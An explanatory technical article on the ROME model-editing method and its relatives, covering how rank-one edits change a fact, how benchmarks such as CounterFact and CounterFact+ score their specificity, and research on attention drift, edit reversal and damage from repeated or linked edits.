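# Side effects and specificity failures of ROME and similar model editing methods

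## How ROME changes a fact and how its precision is scored

Model editing means changing a trained language model's weights, or attaching a small module to the model, so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. Some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong, and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to fix a handful of them is far too expensive. Editing is cheaper, and a researcher who can change one fact by rewriting one matrix also learns something about how the model stores facts.

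A good edit must make the model reliably give the new answer, even when the question is reworded (edit success), and leave everything outside its target unchanged (specificity, which many papers call locality). An edit "leaks" when it changes answers it should not affect. Specificity has proved harder than edit success, both to achieve and to measure.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They describe a fact as a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Paris to Rome. Their main test models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both small by the standards of 2026.

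### What the model computes before it answers

A model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer adds two contributions to every vector, one from attention heads and one from a feed-forward part. Attention heads move information between positions. At "in" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", for example, a head gives each earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their vectors' contents. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the vector. Information flows only forward through the sentence, so the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on later words.

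According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), early feed-forward layers first add many attributes of the tower to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, where attention heads extract the matching attribute, "Paris". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats roughly this account as canonical, with refinements.

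Meng and colleagues decided where ROME should edit a model using a procedure they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored individual internal states to their clean values to see which ones raised the probability of the right answer again. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, the average recovery peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward contributions and 1.6 for attention, so they chose a middle feed-forward layer.

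That inference has not held up well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues) compared tracing with editing for 652 facts in GPT-J. At ROME's default layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained about 0.1 percentage points more. ROME does work at its default layer, but apparently not because the fact is stored there. The location of the strongest tracing effects also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models they are in early attention layers.

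### The edit, step by step

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). It treats W as a lookup table in which the input vector is a key that identifies the subject and the output vector is a value that carries information about the subject.

The first step finds the key. The program runs the model on short texts that end with "Eiffel Tower", records the vector that enters W at the last token of each text, and averages these vectors. The texts begin with random prefixes because the vector varies slightly with what comes before the name. Meng and colleagues used twenty prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, ROME's overall benchmark score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

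Next comes the new value. Here the weights stay fixed, and gradient descent searches for an output vector z that, placed at the subject's last token, makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome". The search minimises

L(z) = average over prefixes of −log P(Rome | prefix + prompt) + KL(edited ‖ original)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The term compares the model's next-token predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" with and without z. It is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the edited model places the tower in Rome but also stops treating it as a tower. The term only partly prevents this. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

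Last, the program writes the pair into the matrix. With k for the key and v for the value that the search found, it needs a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk = v exactly, while the outputs for all other stored keys change as little as possible in total squared error. This is a textbook least-squares problem with a closed-form answer:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the new value and what the layer produced for the Eiffel Tower before the edit. C is the uncentred covariance of keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 vectors from Wikipedia text. It shows which directions are heavily used in ordinary text, and its inverse C⁻¹ steers the change away from them. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics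 processor.

### What happens to every other key

The same formula gives the side effects. Multiply the new matrix by some other key q, belonging to another subject, and the result is

Ŵq = Wq + p(v − Wk), where p = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit moves the layer's output for any key in the same direction, the one the search found for the Eiffel Tower, by a fraction p of the full shift. This fraction is the overlap between that key and the edited key, weighted by the inverse covariance. For the edited key itself, p equals 1 and the layer returns v as intended.

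For example, in two dimensions, let C be the identity matrix, the edited key (1, 0) and the other key (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so the second subject receives 60% of the change meant for the first. If the two coordinates instead have a covariance of 0.75, with each variance still 1, the weighted overlap of the same keys is zero and the second subject receives none of the change. Least squares keeps the total disturbance small across ordinary text, but it does not guarantee a small disturbance for any particular neighbour.

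Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured p between 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were near zero, and they clustered more tightly there in larger models, but every layer of every model had some pairs with heavy overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, p between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped just as completely. Hu and colleagues suspect that such pairs are related in meaning. Shared endings may be a simpler explanation, since a token's vector in the first layer contains little information beyond the token itself. ROME edits later layers, where these pairs may overlap less, although Hu and colleagues found more overlap in general there.

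Side effects can also occur without any overlap between subjects. Because "Tower" comes before the rest of the sentence, the key is the same whether the text continues "is located in" or "was designed by", so the layer writes the new value wherever the subject appears, regardless of what follows. The KL term limits the damage, though it covers only a single prompt, and so do the attention heads in later layers, which select among the subject's attributes. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four open-weight models, the relation changes how strongly different heads draw on the subject's last token. That may be why many other answers about an edited subject stay the same.

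### How CounterFact scores an edit

Two other methods often appear in comparisons with ROME. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proposed norm-constrained fine-tuning, usually shortened to FT-L, which trains the model on the new fact while keeping each weight within a small distance of its starting value. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which inserts up to 10,000 facts in one batch and spreads the change over several layers.

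The older test set, zsRE, is a collection of questions in which each record pairs a fact with a paraphrase and one unrelated question drawn at random. It turned out to detect almost none of the damage from editing, because random questions are rarely close enough to the edited subject to be affected. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterward, whichever method Meng and colleagues used.

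They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement to be edited into the model, to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One example is that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow (the true answer is Ankara). To test specificity, they queried Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other entities with the same relation and the same original object, and sampled ten prompts about them. For Gazi University, these neighbourhood prompts are about the Turkish Red Crescent, the broadcaster TRT Haber and other organisations in Ankara. They chose near neighbours because the model's internal vectors for them should lie close to the subject's, where a linear edit is most likely to affect other facts.

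Two numbers summarise the answers of the edited model:

Neighborhood Score = share of neighbourhood prompts on which P(old object) > P(new object)

Neighborhood Magnitude = average of P(old object) − P(new object)

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Ankara" from 30% to 12% on a prompt about the Red Crescent and raises "Glasgow" from almost nothing to 10%. The prompt counts as a full success in the Score because "Ankara" is still more likely than "Glasgow", and only the Magnitude reflects the drop. Edit success uses the reverse inequality, P(new object) > P(old object), on the edited prompt and its paraphrases.

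These are Meng and colleagues' original 2022 results, in percent except for Magnitude, which is in percentage points. "Fine-tuning" is the version without a limit on how much the weights change.

| Model and method | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Neighborhood Score | Neighborhood Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
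| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 |

The unedited model's Neighborhood Score, 78.1 for GPT-2 XL and 83.0 for GPT-J, is in practice the highest an edited model can reach. ROME scored 2.7 and 4.1 points lower, respectively, while plain fine-tuning severely damaged neighbouring facts and FT-L failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME therefore seemed to change little beyond the target fact. But no neighbourhood prompt mentions the edited subject, a gap that the later CounterFact+ benchmark addressed, and critics have since found other defects in the scores.

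### Changing too much and changing too little

A specificity score also covers only one of the two ways an edit can go wrong. It detects changes to facts that should have stayed the same, but not failures to update facts that should have changed along with the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, draws this distinction. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should also include that sibling when asked about the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince, but its answer about his mother should stay the same.

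A method can score well on specificity because its edits fail. When Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with MEND, an editor that relies on a trained auxiliary network, MEND kept a Neighborhood Score of 83.0 after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, almost the same as the unedited model's. The score stayed high because MEND had hardly changed the model, and its edit success was only 15.7%.

A ROME edit can spread both too far and not far enough, because its effect depends on the overlap between keys and not on how facts are logically related. An unrelated subject with a similar key receives part of the new value, while the edited subject may receive almost none of it when described another way, since the new description produces a different key.

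In informal tests on GPT-2 in 2022, one edit changed the statement that cheese comes from cow's milk, replacing milk with dung. The log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13 for "cheese", which means its probability fell by a factor of roughly three thousand. It also fell for "cheddar" and the other cheeses in the test. Editing "cheddar" affected the others more than editing "cheese" did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method edits a concept and the change carries over to its subtypes. The result for "fromage", the French word for cheese, did not change. The size of these effects depended a good deal on the wording of the prompts.

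Later measurements fit the French result, although they did not include French. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, computed the fraction p between English subjects and their translations in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.21 for German, 0.086 for Chinese and 0.025 for Hindi. Another obstacle they found is that the shift an English edit writes mostly points in a different direction from the one the other language would need.

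The Eiffel Tower edit behaved the same way within English. GPT-2 placed the tower in Rome as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt left the name out, GPT-2 mentioned the Colosseum, and when a prompt started from Paris, it still placed the tower there.

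## How an edit leaks into unrelated answers when its subject is mentioned

CounterFact misses side effects that appear only when a prompt mentions the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, 2023) used ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). When the prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", that were not part of the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues called such edits "loud facts".

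The edited layer writes the new value wherever the Louvre's name appears, so attention heads in later layers can carry that value to any later position, including the one where the model predicts Obama's birthplace.

### Two changes to the benchmark

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built the CounterFact+ benchmark from CounterFact by adding a statement of the edit before every neighbourhood prompt. For example, if an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a CounterFact prompt tests whether the model still gives French as Montesquieu's native language. CounterFact+ uses the same prompt, with the same correct answer, but puts the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." before it.

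The other change is a new measure. The Neighborhood Score and Magnitude look only at the old and new objects, so neither registers a jump in "Vatican". Neighborhood KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit:

NKL = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

Here P is the unedited model's distribution and P\* the edited model's. Invented numbers for a prompt about the Musée d'Orsay, another museum in Paris, show what the older scores can miss:

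| | Paris | Rome | Vatican | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40% | 2% | 1% | 57% |
| After the edit | 40% | 2% | 41% | 17% |

"Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", so the prompt counts as a success, and the Magnitude is 38 points both times. But the model's top answer is now "Vatican". The KL divergence is about 0.65 (with natural logarithms, and if the probabilities of the other tokens all fall in proportion). Nearly all of that comes from the tokens that lost probability. The formula weights each token by its original probability, so the jump in "Vatican" adds very little to the total.

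### What happened to the scores

These are the 2023 Neighborhood Scores on GPT-J, with one edit at a time:

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The three methods score within 0.03 of each other on the original benchmark, where MEMIT looks best, but the simple fine-tuning baseline is well ahead of the other two on CounterFact+.

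A sentence about English pushes even the unedited model towards answering "English", and that model loses 0.20. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest this may be due to recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat what they have just read. The last column subtracts that loss. This correction is rough, because it assumes that the two effects simply add up, but ROME's remaining loss is still larger than 0.20. With the extra sentence, the Magnitude (the average margin in favour of the correct answer) rises from 7 to 11 percentage points for the unedited model but falls from 5 to −12 for the ROME-edited model.

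Smaller models did worse in absolute terms. ROME's score on GPT-2 XL fell from 0.76 to 0.14. After the same subtraction, though, the excess drop shows little trend with model size: it is 0.32 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.36 for GPT-2 XL and 0.26 for GPT-J. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw only preliminary signs that a larger model helps.

FT-L did well here, but in the tests by Meng and colleagues it failed on about half of the paraphrases. An edit that often fails when someone rewords the question is also less likely to leak into unrelated answers.

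The published KL values are around 0.00001, far too small for shifts of this size. The code may have averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing over it, as the formula specifies. Ratios between the values should still be meaningful. On GPT-J, the divergence was about 5 times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, 11 times for MEMIT and 1.6 times for FT-L. ROME's divergence on CounterFact+ was about 3.5 times FT-L's.

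### Attention drift

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause. They kept the CounterFact+ format as their distracting-sentence test and added a relation test, which asks about some other property of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, edited models tend to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". The relation score is the share of prompts on which the true answer is more likely than the edit's new object. Some other properties should change with an edit (a new citizenship might imply a new birthplace), so they had GPT-4 filter out questions related to the edited fact. That left 1,683 edits with their test prompts.

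On GPT-J, a ROME edit cut the relation score from 79.7 to 11.9. The distracting-sentence score fell from 62.0 to 30.4, close to the 2023 result. The ordinary Neighborhood Score fell only slightly, from 82.4 to 80.3.

To find which internal outputs cause the wrong answers, they ran the edited model on the distracting-sentence prompts and stored its internal outputs. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts, replacing its outputs with the stored ones six layers at a time. The edit as a whole lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying only feed-forward outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, mostly near the edited layer, as expected. Copying attention outputs in the middle and upper layers, at the last token of the prompt, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The two effects overlap, since attention passes on the output of the edited feed-forward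 layer.

Wang and colleagues attribute this leakage to attention drift, in which some heads give too much weight to the edited subject after an edit. They measured drift as the KL divergence between attention weights before and after the edit. It correlated with the probability of the wrong answer at 0.49 in the distracting-sentence test and 0.62 in the relation test. The size of the change in the subject's vector, another possible explanation, correlated at only 0.01 and 0.31. Drift onto the subject's last token mattered more than drift onto other tokens.

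Correlations of this strength could have other causes, so the reverse experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model, but kept the edited matrix. The probability of the correct answer rose by 28.6% in one test and 739.2% in the other, though both increases are relative to very low starting probabilities. The probability of the edit's new object fell by 54.0% and 89.6%, respectively.

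An edit may attract attention because ROME's search can easily make the new object likely by finding a vector that later heads weight heavily. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 100 edits to GPT-2 XL while preventing the search from optimising through the attention weights. About half of the facts still reached a probability above 95%. For these easy facts, the distracting-sentence score was 40.3, against 16.0 with ordinary ROME and 56.0 before editing, and success on paraphrases fell from 100% to 91%. For the hard facts, edit success dropped from 98.4% to 71.4%. Ordinary ROME also produced more drift on the facts that were hard to edit under this restriction (a correlation of 0.75).

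*Relation Also Knows* (2024) instead attributes the failure to ROME's key containing nothing about the relation. Its method, RETS, edits a middle-to-late feed-forward layer at the relation's last token. This edit risks changing answers about other subjects with the same relation, so RETS adds a constraint to protect them. The two explanations are compatible, because a value that the layer writes regardless of the question does more harm when attention heads also give it too much weight.

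### A penalty on drift

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to ROME's search for the new value z:

minimise L(z) + γ × D(z), where

D(z) = average over prefixes of the sum, over layers l and heads h in H(l), of KL( A(l,h) ‖ A_z(l,h) )

L(z) is ROME's original objective. A(l,h) is the set of attention weights that head h in layer l assigns from the last token of the edit prompt to all earlier tokens in the unedited model, and A_z(l,h) is the same set with z in place. γ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.01 for ROME on GPT-J. H(l) contains only the heads that now give the subject's last token more weight than any head in that layer did before the edit. Penalizing every head gave worse edit success and specificity.

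The results for ROME, in percent, cover three models:

| Model | Version | Success on paraphrases | Neighborhood Score | Relation score | Distracting-sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Unedited | 17.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| | ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| | ROME + SADR | 96.4 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Unedited | 9.5 | 87.2 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
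| | ROME | 99.5 | 82.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| | ROME + SADR | 96.9 | 83.2 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Unedited | 17.6 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| | ROME | 98.8 | 72.7 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| | ROME + SADR | 96.1 | 74.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

SADR recovers a good part of the loss in the distracting-sentence test but leaves most of the damage in the relation test, where GPT-J still scores more than 50 points lower than before editing. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which constraining attention would not restore.

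The repair lowers the paraphrase score by about three points, but that score depends only on whether the new object is more probable than the old one. The average probability of the new object on GPT-J's paraphrases fell much further, from 76.9% to 53.7%, so the repaired edits are noticeably weaker.

The largest model in the table had the worst distracting-sentence score. When the edit sentence came first, a ROME edit also lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy on an unrelated multiple-choice test of physical common sense from 76.5% to 72.8%, though GPT-J showed no such loss. The problem also affects methods that don't compute a new value for a subject's key. MEND scored below 6% on the distracting-sentence test, as did WISE, which stores edits in a separate side memory.

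### Does the old fact survive?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, go further and argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excessive attention. On their account, an edit overrides the old fact without removing it from the model.

Their main evidence is a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the edited weight matrix. A zero deletes the weight at that position rather than restoring its old value. They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, each with its own edited matrix. The training rewarded masks that made the original object more likely than the new one, deleted few weights and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The resulting mask deletes 10% of the layer's weights. On 1,700 edits outside the training set, it restored the preference for the original object in 82% of cases, and the model's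 top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77%. For ten relations absent from training, the reversal rate was 77%, though only 59% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

The mask also repaired some general damage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text averaged 17.8 before editing, 44.5 after a ROME edit and 25.7 with the mask applied. For Llama 3.2, the ROME edit barely changed perplexity, from 9.5 to 9.6, and the mask raised it slightly, to 10.1.

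In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and attention contributions rose sharply in the layers after it. The mask removed most of this increase, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before.

The 82% needs a baseline before it can be used as evidence that the old fact survives. Unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true object the higher probability in only about 78% of CounterFact cases, according to figures from Meng and colleagues, so the mask does about as well on this measure as having no edit. The comparison is rough because Holmov and colleagues used ten selected relations. But a mask trained to favour original objects might have learned to favour common answers, such as French for a native language, without recovering anything about the particular subject. The result for unseen relations counts against this, and so does a later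 test. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained such masks on edits by MEMIT and four other methods, not including ROME, and applied them to unedited models. Recall of facts mostly fell, in GPT-2 XL from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. The masks therefore do not seem to supply answers, but they do delete weights that the model needs for other facts.

Better evidence comes from a method that involves no training, so it could not have learned the answers. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be ranked by size. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the largest piece from the ROME-edited matrix without using any information about the edit. In GPT-2 XL, where the largest piece is almost exactly the edit, this restored the original next-token prediction for 87% of edits, and the new answer remained in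 only 7%. In newer models the edit is spread over several pieces, so removing one is not enough. With up to fifteen removed, the best recovery rates were 80% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B.

This result is less surprising given ROME's formula, which only adds an update to the old matrix. "Suppressed" and "erased" are each partly right, because the edit overwrites one layer's response to one key, but the rest of the model retains enough to produce the old answer once that response no longer interferes.

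Prompts can sometimes do the same without any change to the weights. Baser and colleagues placed sixteen trained vectors in front of each question, and the pre-edit prediction returned for 80% of held-out edits, averaged over three models and the same five editing methods. With MEMIT, the vectors altered the subject's key so much that the edit's contribution shrank by 64% to 87%, but it shrank about as much for facts where the old prediction did not return. The vectors also raised recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they do more than undo edits. Baser and colleagues caution that recovery does not prove that the old knowledge is intact.

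*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker support. In its tests, ROME-edited Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the text added before the prompt. But that text always contained or described the old answer (one example asks whether Joe Biden is the President), and the researchers had selected cases in which such reversions occur. As with CounterFact+, the added text could sway a model that had never been edited.

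The claim that edits cannot work without over-attention is also less well supported than the claim that old answers can be recovered. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They concluded that edits need the mechanism the mask blocks, but more than a third of edits still succeeded. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, also on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer with high probability for about half of the facts, even though the search could not exploit the attention weights. For those facts, much of the over-attention seems avoidable.

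## What reversed, linked and repeated edits damage

CounterFact and CounterFact+ test one edit at a time, but a model in use would receive many edits, some concerning the same fact. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using facts from Wikidata.

### Edits that bear on the same fact

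A reverse edit changes a relation from one side and then from the other. For example, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The later edit should override the earlier one, so the model should stop giving Jacques as Marie's husband.

A composite edit links two subjects through a "tied fact" that neither edit changes, such as that *Hamlet* is a notable work by Shakespeare. One edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The model should then give German as the language of *Hamlet*. If it still prefers French, Li and colleagues call this knowledge conflict. They use two main measures:

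Conflict Score = share of edit pairs for which P(new fact) > P(old fact)

Tied Fact Damage = (P₁(tied fact) − P₂(tied fact)) / P₁(tied fact)

The probability of a fact is the probability the model assigns to its object after a prompt with its subject and relation. The old fact is the one the earlier edit wrote, such as that Marie's husband is Jacques. The Conflict Score and P₂ are measured on the model after both edits, and P₁ on the model after only the first edit.

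The Conflict Score has an explicit and an implicit version. In the Marie example, the explicit version compares the old fact with the later edit's statement that Jacques's wife is Maurice. The implicit version compares the old fact with the converse, that Maurice's husband is Jacques, which neither edit states. For *Hamlet*, the implicit version compares German with French as the play's language.

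These results are in percent. Lower is better only in the last column, and "fine-tuning" again means the version without a limit.

| Model and method | Same fact edited twice | Reverse, explicit | Reverse, implicit | Composite, implicit | Tied Fact Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 78.9 | 80.3 | 15.2 | 57.7 | 88.8 |
| MEND | 91.0 | 88.9 | 15.3 | 81.4 | 72.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 69.6 |
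| MEMIT | 83.9 | 51.4 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.6 | 4.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| MEND | 95.9 | 88.9 | 6.4 | 73.5 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 55.2 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 64.5 |

ROME almost always succeeds when the second edit changes the same fact again, but it never passes the implicit reverse test. This failure follows almost directly from the method, which writes one value at Marie's key and another at Jacques's key. Nothing makes "Jacques" more likely after "Maurice's husband is", and a prompt about Marie still retrieves the earlier edit at full strength. The later edit changed the old fact's probability by less than 1%.

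This looks more like a failure to propagate the edit than damage. Li and colleagues connect it to the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also classifies the conflict tests under generalization, not specificity. Fine-tuning did remove 71% of the old fact's probability in GPT-2 XL and 97% in GPT-J, but unconstrained fine-tuning also damages neighbouring facts, so this does not necessarily mean that the edit propagated correctly.

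Some of the composite failures may not be failures. In one pair from the dataset, an edit gives Philip Leakey a new father, and the test then expects the model to name that person as the spouse of Philip's mother, Mary, even though parents don't have to be married to each other.

Tied Fact Damage is harder to excuse. In the published examples, the tied fact is about the subject of the later edit (Shakespeare or Philip Leakey), so it depends on the same key that the edit overwrites. ROME's figures of 69.6% and 81.0% therefore fit the low relation scores that Wang and colleagues measured after ROME edits. The best figure in the column, 24.6%, is for MEMIT on a model where only 79% of MEMIT's single edits succeeded.

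### Changing a fact and changing it back

Li and colleagues' other test, the round edit, replaces a correct answer with a wrong one and then changes it back. It uses questions with several correct answers. James J. Lovelace, for instance, studied at the United States Military Academy, Indiana University and the Naval War College, among other places. A good round trip should leave the model as likely as before to give each of them. The main measure counts the answers that lost probability:

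Ignore Rate = (number of other correct answers with P(after) < P(before)) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of correct answers, and "other" excludes the one that the edits removed and restored. The correct answers are close in meaning in the easy half of the dataset and further apart in the hard half.

ROME's edits succeeded more than 99% of the time, but its Ignore Rate was 67% for both models in the easy half, and 74% (GPT-2 XL) and 79% (GPT-J) in the hard half. MEMIT's Ignore Rate was between 50% and 72%. Both methods did better than plain fine-tuning (74% to 97%) and MEND (88% to 91%). Li and colleagues conclude that editing can irreversibly damage a model's knowledge, an effect they call knowledge distortion.

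The Ignore Rate alone cannot support so strong a claim, because it counts a fall from 4% to 3.9% the same as a fall to zero. It would be about 50% even if edits only moved probabilities up and down at random. Some loss is also unavoidable, because the return edit makes the original answer as likely as it can instead of restoring its earlier probability, which leaves less for the other answers. Anyone who kept a copy of the original matrix can reverse the change.

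A further measure, Distortion, accounts for the size of the changes. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the model's probabilities for the correct answers before and after the round trip, so lower is better. ROME beats fine-tuning only on GPT-J, where it scores 14.0 against 16.1 in the hard half. On GPT-2 XL it does worse, with 14.9 against 11.4.

Li and colleagues' remedy, multi-label editing, uses MEMIT to write three correct answers at once instead of one. The Ignore Rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.7%. This is not very surprising, because the method directly raises the probability of the answers being tested. In the hard half, edit success fell only from 88.1% to 86.6% for GPT-2 XL, but from 99.7% to 80.3% for GPT-J. Whoever makes the edit must also know the other correct answers beforehand, and someone correcting a single outdated fact may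 not.

### Which facts cause and suffer side effects

Nobody knows exactly which facts a model trained on ordinary text has learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, a BlackboxNLP workshop paper, by inventing all the facts. They connected 200 entities through 50 relations and trained small GPT-2-type models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until the models gave about 99% of the facts correctly. They used one set of facts in which any two entities were equally likely to be connected, and another in which a few entities were very well connected, as in real data. They then edited the models with ROME.

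After an edit, the models still answered correctly on at least 99% of facts about other subjects with the same relation, but on only 17% to 57% of other facts about the edited subject. The pattern is the same as with tied facts, but here the researchers fully controlled what the models knew.

Edits to well-connected subjects did the most harm. In the more realistic set, the correlation between a subject's number of connections and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in the uniform set. Part of this is probably because well-connected subjects have more facts that can be damaged, if an edit mostly harms facts about its own subject. Edits that moved the subject's vector further also tended to do more harm, except in the 24-layer model trained on the more realistic set, where the correlation was about zero.

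Takahashi and colleagues report that, in all six models, the facts about the edited subject that broke had relations more similar to the edited relation than the facts that stayed intact. They also report that facts are damaged more when the vectors for their objects lie in a crowded region, but the evidence is weak because the difference was tiny in most of the models and reversed in one. Their last factor, how far a fact's final vector moves for a given change in the subject's vector, separates broken from intact facts in every model, but it is close to a description of the damage rather than an explanation.

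### Repeated edits and sudden collapse

Sequential editing, which applies one edit after another to the same model, can damage general abilities as well as factual knowledge. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic reasoning, summarization and sentiment analysis. With ROME, performance fluctuated but generally declined as edits accumulated. The sharpest drop came from a different method, KN, which alters individual neurons. A single KN edit reduced performance to nearly zero on every task.

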